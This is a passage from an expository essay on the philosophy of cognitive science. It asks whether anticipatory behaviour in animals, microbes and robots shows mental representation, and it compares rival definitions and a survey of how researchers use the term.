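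Macaque politics may be less demanding than it looks. According to the KLI, the research institute where he is a fellow, Enrico Petracca argues that representation-hunger is an unreliable guide to social behaviour, because a complex task need not make complex demands on whoever performs it. The simple rule shows how this could be true of the macaques.

### Who has to prove what

When both explanations fit, Facchin uses Morgan's Canon, the rule of preferring explanations that involve lower faculties to those that involve higher ones, to put the burden of proof on representationalists. Following Ramsey, he points out that both sides accept that behaviour depends on inner states, but representationalists also claim that these states represent things, so they should supply the evidence. Facchin notes that researchers have held explanations of human abilities to the same standard. Noam Chomsky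 had to argue that conditioning couldn't explain how people learn and follow the rules of language before he could bring representations back into the study of language in 1959.

This is fair to anyone who claims that macaques represent rank. It doesn't help someone who claims that no animal represents anything. That claim is much larger and also needs support, as Facchin concedes in a note. Clark and Toribio said only that it had not yet received enough.

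Applying the canon to representations also assumes that association is the lower faculty and involves no representations. Facchin infers this from the way comparative psychologists contrast "merely associative" explanations with cognitive ones, but the items that an association links may be representations. The macaque could associate the rival with wariness directly, which needs no representation of the female, or through a state specific to her, which may well involve one. The canon favours the direct association only until a test like the one above distinguishes the two.

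### Whether perception is already representation-hungry

Facchin's second argument grants the presupposition. He says representationalists already regard perception and movement as representation-hungry. A ball with a radius of 10 centimetres seen from 5 metres makes the same image on the retina as one with a radius of 20 centimetres seen from 10 metres. The image alone isn't enough to tell which ball is there, so even a visible ball is abstract by Clark and Toribio's definition. Many different movements can likewise achieve the same result. Signals from the body also arrive late. "We effectively live in the past," Franklin and Wolpert wrote in 2011. Representationalists therefore say that the brain lacks current information about its own limbs, which makes a moving arm absent in the relevant sense.

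But Clark and Toribio had conceded that robots without representations could perceive and move. If perceiving and moving are representation-hungry tasks, those robots were already doing such tasks without representations.

The argument does expose a weakness in the definition, which puts a delayed signal from an elbow in the same class as a grooming session that ended last week. But explaining one member of that class doesn't necessarily explain the others. We can't learn how a macaque keeps track of its rivals from a robot that steers round a chair. Those robots also didn't face the task that led representationalists to propose emulators, which was reaching quickly and accurately with delayed signals. Representationalists can therefore accept that the robots solved their own tasks without conceding that they solved this one.

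Facchin expects representationalists to answer that Clark and Toribio were thinking of offline or higher-level cognition. He replies that they would have said so, and that anti-representationalists have in any case offered explanations of pretence, mathematics and imagination. Degenaar and Myin mention one such proposal, a 2002 model of imagined action by van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager. If explanations like this succeed, they answer the challenge without the argument about perception.

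### Infants and public symbols

Radical enactivists, who follow Hutto and Myin in denying that basic minds have content, hold instead that people learn to deal with "potentially absent" targets by using public symbols such as clay tokens, numerals and words. Rolla's *Do babies represent?* defines such targets as ones we can't explore directly with our senses and movements, as when we plan, remember or infer. On this account, children acquire the ability gradually with language, at around the age of three. Evidence that younger infants have representations would count against the account.

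Rolla discusses several experiments that seem to provide it. In one, Baillargeon and DeVos got infants used to a short toy carrot and a tall one sliding behind a screen, then cut a window in the upper half of the screen. The short carrot could pass below the window unseen. The tall one should have appeared in the window, but the experimenters hid it and brought out an identical carrot on the other side. Infants of three and a half months looked longer at this impossible event, but three-month-olds showed no significant difference.

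Rolla accepts that the infants were surprised but rejects the inference that they had representations, comparing it to an old argument about hallucination. Someone who hallucinates a dagger seems to see what a person in front of a real dagger sees. According to the argument, the hallucinator must be aware of something in the mind, since there is no dagger, and so must everyone who sees a real one. This reasoning depends on the assumption that the same thing explains both cases. Rolla thinks researchers make a similar assumption when they use infants' reactions to impossible events to explain ordinary perception. He instead explains the surprise by bodily habits and unfulfilled anticipation.

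The objection works well against the conclusion that infants represent everything they see, but it is less effective for the carrot, which is out of sight behind the screen. Habit may lead an infant to expect tall things to show above low edges, but to apply that expectation here, the infant must retain the height of the carrot it has just seen. A brief trace of recent input would be enough for this, so the result doesn't establish a representation either. Other experiments that Rolla describes are less relevant. In one, the infants could see a box throughout, while a hidden rod held it up with only 15% of its base on a platform. They looked longer at this box than at a properly supported one.

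Animals are a harder problem for the radical enactivist account than infants. Macaques don't use numerals or words, so if some of their behaviour depends on absent things, they can't have learned it the way the account proposes for people. Radical enactivists would have to treat it as basic cognition and explain it by habits or associations. That explanation is plausible if the macaques follow the simple rule about wariness, but much less so if they would challenge the rival as soon as the female lost her rank.

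### Mechanisms without content

Another proposal is to keep the inner states but drop their content. Kohar (2023) uses the "new mechanistic" account of explanation, on which to explain something is to describe its parts, what they do and how they are organised, as when we explain the movement of a clock's hands by describing its gears. Kohar argues that what a brain state is about is not one of the things that make up a mechanism. Kohar (2025) applies this approach to representation-hungry tasks, but Facchin reports that this and similar attempts have not convinced representationalists.

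For the macaques, such an explanation might describe, only in terms of cells and signals, how seeing the rival beside the female strengthens certain connections and how these later inhibit an attack. This would meet Clark and Toribio's challenge if it explained the whole pattern of behaviour, including what the macaque does when the female loses her rank. But to find those connections, researchers would probably have to look for cells that respond differently to rivals that have groomed her than to rivals that haven't. They would be relying on what the cells seem to be about, even if the finished description didn't mention it.

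## The cases compared under rival definitions of representation

If the simple rule about wariness fully explains the macaques' behaviour, each macaque still has a lasting inner state that fits the facts about its rivals and guides how it treats them. Some philosophers would call that state a representation and others a habit, even if they agreed on every detail of the mechanism, because they disagree about what a state has to do to count as a representation.

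### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to show that it functions as one and is not merely a link in a causal chain. Ramsey calls this the *job description challenge* and illustrates it with a biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump. The biologist should be able to explain how the part moves something from one place to another. If the part only absorbs a chemical, it is a sponge and the biologist is wrong to call it a pump.

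Explaining where a state gets its content does not meet the challenge. Someone could understand that a compass needle carries information about north because the earth's magnetic field turns it, without knowing that walkers use it to find their way. The compass is a representation because of that use. Nobody inside the brain reads its states, so a theory of the mind has to describe a use that needs no reader but is still recognisably the use of a representation.

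Ramsey doubts that a neat definition will help. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed in 1980 that X designates Y for some process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey objects that what his stomach does with a cold beer depends on what he ate earlier, but the beer doesn't designate his lunch. He prefers to work out how a supposed representation operates and then ask whether it operates enough like maps, signs and thoughts. He admits that this leaves room for judgement, but he thinks that giving the word a technical meaning would be worse, because a doctor who called viruses "representations" wouldn't thereby have a representational theory of disease.

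### Why detectors fail and maps pass

Neuroscientists often say a brain cell represents a face or an edge because it responds reliably to one. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, reviews Ramsey's case against counting such detectors as representations. Every effect depends on its causes, so reliable response is far too common to make something a representation. Nor is it enough that the detector exists because of what it responds to. A gun's designer includes a firing pin because it responds to the trigger and makes the gun fire, but the pin represents nothing. Ramsey also imagines planting a tree for shade. He plants it because the length of its shadow depends on the position of the sun, but he uses the shadow to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is.

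The receptors with which *E. coli* senses aspartate seem comparable to a gun's firing pin, which Ramsey says responds to the trigger without representing it. Ramsey also rejects "tacit" representation, the idea that a system represents whatever its dispositions are suited to. By that standard, a vase would represent the fact that it will break if someone hits it hard enough. The genetic link that makes a bacterium prepare for maltose when it meets lactose would not count as a representation either, since it is only a disposition to make certain proteins after meeting a certain sugar.

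Maps do better under Ramsey's definition, by which a structure inside a system is a representation if its parts relate to one another as the parts of the target do, and if the system uses it in place of the target to solve a problem. The structure of a rat's inner map might match many things besides the maze, but the map is about the maze because the rat is trying to get through it. The grid in the robot Murphy easily meets this definition. An emulator for reaching meets it if its parts correspond to parts of the arm.

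This account does not require the target to be absent. A rat could use an inner map while its whiskers were touching the walls, just as a driver can follow a street map while on the street it shows. Using a map as a substitute makes offline use possible, but the map already serves as a substitute during online use.

Tonneau thinks Ramsey's argument proves too much, because Ramsey's own analysis puts all inner representations in doubt. Driftwood that happens to lie in the shape of a route to a lake is not a map until someone uses it as one, and nobody inside a brain uses anything as a map. But the driftwood needs a reader only because nothing else connects its shape to anyone's route. In Murphy, the wiring connects the grid to the arm's path, so the grid is used without a reader. If an engineer added an obstacle to the grid while the camera was off, the arm would later take a different path,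 one suited to a world that contained the obstacle.

Tonneau also points out that maps may be less distinctive than Ramsey supposes. In 1930 the behaviourist Clark Hull suggested that an organism exposed to a regular sequence of events acquires an "intimate functional copy" of it, which can later run by itself. Tonneau counts this copy as a map in Ramsey's sense, though Ramsey does not. If Tonneau is right, the slime mould's oscillators might also count as maps, because they copy the rhythm of the dry pulses and slow the cell down when the next pulse is due.

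Ramsey has since applied the challenge to current neuroscience in a paper with the neuroscientist John Krakauer. *Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, summarises the paper, which responds to work from 2024 on how to test for neural representations. Krakauer and Ramsey hold that treating neural states as "causal mediators", which merely pass effects along, often explains and predicts as much as treating them as representations. They want stronger evidence for representation, such as evidence of how higher-level brain operations consume the state.

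### Definitions that include seeing what is there

Fred Dretske, whose theory Ramsey's firing pin targets, builds representation out of correlation. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain how. One state *indicates* another if the two are strongly correlated. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year and, in a dry region, that a lot of rain fell that year. An indicator becomes a representation when it acquires the function of indicating something. Dretske's main example is a rat in a box with a light and a lever:

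1. When the light goes on, some state C in the rat's brain indicates it, but C doesn't yet make the rat press the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
3. After more such rewards, C begins to cause pressing.
4. C gained this control because it indicates the light, so it now has the function of indicating the light, and represents it.

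Dretske distinguishes what triggers a behaviour from what explains why the trigger is connected to that behaviour. Lockery and Stich illustrate this with a thermostat that opens a garage door on hot days. Warm air bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. That explains why the door opened, but not why anyone connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house. Similarly, C is connected to pressing in the rat because C indicates the light.

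The light is on whenever C performs its function, so Dretske's definition covers the perception of present things. The rat may also expect food, but C would represent the light even if the rat didn't. Lockery and Stich found that Dretske's theory agreed well with what biologists knew about conditioning. They considered it a poor model of human thought but a useful notion for animal psychology, and they suspected there are several kinds of representation.

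According to Ruth Millikan, a state is a representation if its consumer needs the state to match the world in order to do its job in the normal way. When a mouse sees a cat and freezes, the circuits that make it freeze help the mouse only if there is a cat, so the mouse's visual state represents a cat in full view. Ramsey objects that Millikan doesn't adequately explain what it means for one part of a brain to consume another part's state. He adds that she seems to count even the flow of adrenalin in a threatening situation as close to a representation.

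Nicholas Shea's definition also depends on use. A state represents something if the system performs a task by exploiting a correlation or a similarity of structure between the state and the world. A detector can therefore qualify if its correlation with something explains how the animal succeeds. Krakauer objects to positing representations where they seem unnecessary for explaining behaviour. Shea treats this objection as fundamental in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a reply to reviewers of his book of the same name.

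Tyler Burge sets a test that mere detectors fail. An animal perceives, and so represents, when it has *perceptual constancy*, the ability to track a property of an object while the stimulation from the object changes. Size is a simple example. If an object of height s is at distance d, the angle θ that it takes up in an animal's view is about s/d, so

s = θd

A cat 30 centimetres tall takes up about 0.06 radians of a mouse's view at 5 metres and 0.03 radians at 10 metres, the same as a toy cat 15 centimetres tall at 5 metres. A mouse that responded only to the angle would treat the distant cat and the toy alike. A mouse that treated the real cat the same way at both distances, and the toy differently, would be tracking size. *E. coli* fails this test because it responds to changes in concentration at its own surface, not to an object beyond it. The jumping spider *Portia* may pass, since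 turning a lure to face another way didn't affect whether it attacked.

An animal could satisfy all four definitions without anticipating anything. One example would be a toad that snaps at prey in view and loses interest as soon as the prey is hidden. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reports that Karen Neander takes a toad's visual state to represent a moving wormlike stimulus, while Shea takes it to represent a nutritious flying object. Both describe what it represents as being "there, now". If the toad's brain also corrected for distance, Burge would have reason to agree that it represents its prey. On any of these definitions, constitutive necessity is false, because a state can be a representation without being available offline. Evidential necessity becomes doubtful too, because many animals that only react to what they see would have representations.

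### Absence, and content as a gloss

Nico Orlandi's own definition is much closer to the criterion, since it treats representing as coordinating with what is absent. Whether seeing a present cat counts as representing it depends on what "absent" covers. If "absent" means out of reach of the senses, a mouse that watches a cat cross the yard isn't representing the cat. But the far side of the cat sends no light to the mouse, and the light that reaches the mouse doesn't determine the cat's size. If these count as absent, most perception involves representation, and the definition excludes little more than simple detectors. Facchin's argument about perception and representation-hungry tasks relied on the same ambiguity.

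Zina Ward proposes a different kind of decoupling for states that direct behaviour, such as motor commands. As Sprevak and Fallon describe her proposal, such a state is a representation and not just a trigger if it can bring about its outcome without depending on any one behaviour. The target can be present throughout. For example, a mouse that could reach its shelter by running, climbing or swimming might have a state that directs it to the shelter and not just a trigger for running.

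Frances Egan rejects the assumption, shared by most of these definitions, that content belongs to the inner state itself. In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she denies that any special relation connects a mental state to what it is about, and holds that a state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none. David Marr's theory of vision illustrates her view. According to Marr, the visual system takes in light intensities at different points and computes how sharply they change, which helps it find edges. Egan accepts that the system performs this computation, but treats "edge" as a gloss that scientists add to explain what the computation is for.

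Egan thinks the toad's case supports her view. "Wormlike stimulus" suits a scientist studying how the toad's visual mechanism works today, "nutritious flying object" suits one asking how it evolved, and she holds that neither is strictly correct. Orlandi replies that uncertainty about exactly what the toad's neurons represent doesn't mean that they represent nothing. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter in one setting and a tyre gauge in another, but it measures something definite in each. Ramsey (2021) argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that views like Egan's either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into one of two other positions, realism about representations or the denial that they exist. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can be both a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about their content.

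Egan's view also affects the distinction between online and offline use. A state is offline only relative to a target, so if the choice of target is a gloss, whether the state is offline is partly a gloss too. The state inside a warmed *E. coli*, for example, is offline if it stands for low oxygen but online if it stands for being inside an animal. An experimenter can narrow the choice of target by changing one candidate and holding the other fixed, as Vale and colleagues did when they removed the shelter but left the rest of the platform in place. That supports Orlandi's reply, at least for mice.

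### The cases side by side

In the table below, a vehicle counts as found if researchers have identified a physical state that could do the representing, whether or not it has been shown to represent anything. Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argued that neuroscientists now routinely observe representations. Their examples include cells in the prefrontal cortex that keep firing after a stimulus has gone, which they call "uncoupled" representations. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disagrees. Brain scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, and inferring neural activity from those changes is not the same as observing it. An electrode comes closer to observing a cell's activity, but not all neural activity is representational, so someone still has to show that this activity meets a theory's conditions for representation.

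Bence Nanay argued in 2022 that scientists have reason to believe in representations because they can manipulate them. Drayson similarly replies that the manipulations Nanay describes depend on theory. The experiments in which rats learned to activate place cells for distant places seem open to the same reply, because a computer had to decode a place from the firing before researchers could reward the rats. The researchers clearly manipulated neural activity, but they need a theory to justify calling it a representation.

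By the same reasoning, an animal can have representations even if nobody has found a vehicle for them. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Kenneth Aizawa points out that brain scientists often posit unseen states because these best explain observed behaviour. The grades of decouplability in the table come from Gładziejewski.

| Case | What it anticipates or acts on | Is the target absent? | Vehicle found? | Decouplability shown | Does the system detect error? |
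|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* given lactose | Maltose | Yes | Yes, switched-on genes | Strong, if the state is about maltose | No |
| Cyanobacteria | Dusk, winter | Yes | Yes, the clock proteins | Strong | Not shown |
| Slime mould | The next dry pulse | Yes | Only in a model | Strong, if the model is right | Not in the model |
| Fielder | The ball's landing | Ball in view, landing still to come | No | None needed while running | Not shown |
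| Dragonfly | A hidden target's position | Yes, for up to half a second | A candidate neuron | Unclear, since use was not tested | Not shown |
| Person reaching | The arm's position | No, but its signals are late | Not established | Disputed | Yes |
| Murphy | The arm's later positions | Yes, when planning | Yes, the grid | Strong | Not during a reach |
| Diana monkeys | An eagle or leopard | Yes | No | Strong, if they represent the predator | Not shown |
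| Tits, orangutans | A snake, a model predator | Yes | No | Not established | Not shown |
| Mice | A shelter | Yes | No | Strong | Yes |
| *Portia* | Prey at the end of a detour | Yes, for much of the route | No | Strong, if it retains the prey | Suggestive |
| Rats at a fork | A reward and the way to it | Often | Yes, place cells | Strong for remembered goals | For the reward, not the path |
| Jays, apes, ravens | A later need or use | Yes | No | Strong, if they predict the need | Not shown |
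| Macaques | A female's help in a fight | Yes | No | Strong, if they represent the female | Not shown |

The criterion of absence barely separates the cases, because bacteria, mice and ravens all act in ways that suit absent things. Strong decouplability separates them only slightly better, and several of its entries depend on what the state is about. A bacterium's switched-on maltose genes are strongly decouplable from maltose but not from lactose, which may be all the cell detects.

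Fewer of the cases show error detection. A mouse that changes course when it finds its shelter gone has far more in common with a person correcting a reach than with a bacterium that makes proteins for a sugar that never arrives. Few of the experiments tested for error detection, so the blanks in this column are not evidence that the other animals can't do it. Researchers could test jays and ravens by changing a cache or a tool after the bird has stored it and recording whether the bird's first reaction depends on what it had stored.

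It is also hard to settle the matter by examining vehicles, the inner states that would carry the representations. Biologists know the most about these states in microbes, where few people expect to find representations, and almost nothing about the states behind the choices of ravens and macaques. Rats are the main exception to this pattern.

### Where the definitions agree and where they split

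Not all of these philosophers have discussed the states in the next table, so some of the verdicts are inferences from their definitions. The last column uses a simple definition, on which any state that can guide behaviour offline is a representation.

| Inner state | Dretske, Millikan, Shea | Burge | Ramsey | Offline definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*'s response to aspartate | Probably | No | No | No |
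| Cyanobacterial clock | Probably | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Sight of a visible cat, with size constancy | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a model | No |
| Murphy's grid while planning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse's vector to a hidden shelter | Yes | Not by itself | Probably | Yes |

Burge's test and the offline definition each admit a case that the other excludes. A mouse that sees a cat at its true size meets Burge's test, but it fails the offline definition if it forgets the cat the moment the cat disappears. Murphy meets the offline definition because it can plan a reach with its camera off, but it fails Burge's test because its grid has no constancy, since each unit corresponds to a point in an image and not to an object. The results differ because Burge's test requires a state to track the object that causes the stimulation, while the offline definition requires that the state can be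 used without the stimulation.

The definitions differ mainly on simple detectors. Dretske, Millikan and Shea count a state with the right history or use as a representation, even if it only connects a stimulus to a suitable response. Ramsey does not, because he thinks such states function as relays. This disagreement matters a great deal for microbes but very little for the mouse, whose vector points to the shelter from anywhere on the platform and can be wrong. The mouse has a representation on most of these definitions, and most who would deny this also deny that any animal's brain contains representations.

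### What researchers mean by the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed scientists and philosophers about how they apply the term "representation". They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. 736 people completed it. Respondents read about experiments in which people looked at pictures of faces and other things while researchers recorded from a brain area that responds to faces. They then rated six descriptions of the brain activity on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree": that it represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it.

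The survey had four parts:

- *Scale*: the activity came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area. This made very little difference to the answers.
- *Specificity*: the area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces. Among neuroscientists the difference was not significant (p = 0.059).
- *Function*: the area's activity merely correlated with faces, or also contributed to a wider network. Favela and Machery found no effect on the use of "represents".
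- *Error*: an area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house, and philosophers were less unwilling.

A very large majority of respondents agreed that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists judged whether a particular brain response was a representation, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle instead of splitting into two camps. These respondents were more comfortable with the terms "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about".

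Favela and Machery concluded that researchers' concept of representation is imprecise, perhaps too imprecise to distinguish a representation from a natural sign. Smoke is a sign of fire but can't misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a city. They suggested that scientists should either sharpen the concept or drop it. In the discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), they added a third option, accepting the vagueness because it may be useful. Biologists in different fields use "gene" in different ways, for example, and a loose shared meaning may help them talk to one another. Favela still preferred to get rid of the term.

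The replies disagree about whether the survey found a problem. Richmond argues in a 2023 commentary that the survey's design didn't suit its purpose and that Favela and Machery made an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, finds it odd to treat wide use of a word as an "ism" when nobody is sure what its users are committed to. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Ben Baker*, consider this a strength of their framing, because they wanted to show that researchers regard representations as important. Hipólito welcomes the survey in *Representation crisis* (2024), which presents mental representations as meanings that people develop over a lifetime within a culture, not as states of the brain.

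Rosa Cao, a philosopher who took part in the 2025 discussion, has no objection to neuroscientists' using "representation" for things that have little to do with thought. She thinks the only harm comes from switching between the two uses and pretending to have explained thought. Krakauer, by contrast, calls tolerance of imprecision "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation" in *Where did real representations go*. In the discussion, he said that anyone who spent a week on a neurology ward would never doubt that mental representations exist, because patients can lose them selectively. But he also thinks that most intelligent behaviour doesn't involve them, and gives the example of an arctic fox, which gets by without worrying about what ice is.

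Krakauer's position would leave very few animals with representations, even among those that anticipate. But losing the ability to think about absent things after a brain injury shows only that people have this ability and that it depends on the brain. It doesn't show that mice lack simpler versions, any more than the loss of speech shows that other animals can't communicate.

In every part of the survey, the stimulus that set off the brain activity was in front of the person. Respondents who hold an offline definition, on which representations need absent targets, would have had good reason to hesitate, as would those who wanted to know more about how the brain used the activity. An additional scenario could describe the same brain area becoming active a minute after the face had gone, just as the person picks that face out from memory. If agreement with "represents" rose sharply, the middling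 answers would partly reflect a shared view about absence instead of uncertainty. If it stayed the same, few researchers would seem to hold the offline definition.

### Whether one definition is needed

Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* describes a dispute that lacks an agreed definition of representation. Some researchers think that chimpanzees represent what other chimpanzees see, while others think they represent only cues such as gaze direction. The philosopher Robert Lurz proposed an experiment to decide between these views. A low-ranking chimpanzee would learn that a dominant one takes real yellow bananas but leaves fake orange ones. It would learn separately that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. In the test, a real banana would lie behind a red screen from the dominant chimpanzee's point of view. If the low-ranking chimpanzee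 went for it, Lurz would conclude that it knew the banana looked orange to the dominant one.

Buckner replies that the chimpanzee may only have learned to treat a yellow object behind a red screen like an orange object in the open. A sceptic can always object in this way, by claiming that an animal represents only the evidence it uses to detect something, not the thing itself. People recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell, so a sceptic could also claim that nobody represents cows. Buckner concludes that researchers should either agree on what it takes to represent another's mental state or stop describing the dispute in terms of representation.

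The Diana monkey experiments could lead to the same impasse. If an eagle alarm reduced the monkeys' response to a silent stuffed eagle, the state the alarm produced would not be only about shrieks. A sceptic could then say it was about a combination of eagle sounds and eagle looks. More experiments would add cues to the list, but the sceptic would never have to accept that the monkeys represent eagles unless both sides had agreed in advance how varied the cues would have to be.

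The parties to a dispute can agree on a definition of "representation" without all of science adopting it. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa, in another paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, argue that the word's ambiguity is an advantage because it leaves neuroscientists with options while nobody knows what finished explanations of cognition will look like. Leaving the word ambiguous is reasonable for a laboratory that wants to know which cells respond to faces, since its results don't depend on the definition. But anyone who wants to use anticipation as evidence of representation needs a definition, because the strength of that evidence depends on it.

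An invented example shows how the definition of representation can change the strength of the evidence from a test of anticipation, even when the species and their behaviour stay the same. Out of 100 species, 30 pass the test. On a broad definition that includes perception, 60 species have representations, and 20 of those 60 pass, along with 10 of the other 40. Passing then multiplies the odds that a species has representations by (20/60)/(10/40), or about 1.3, and failing multiplies them by about 0.9. On a narrow definition that requires an inner map, only 15 species have representations, and 13 of them pass, along with 17 of the other 85. Passing then multiplies the odds by about 4.3, and failing multiplies them by about 0.17.
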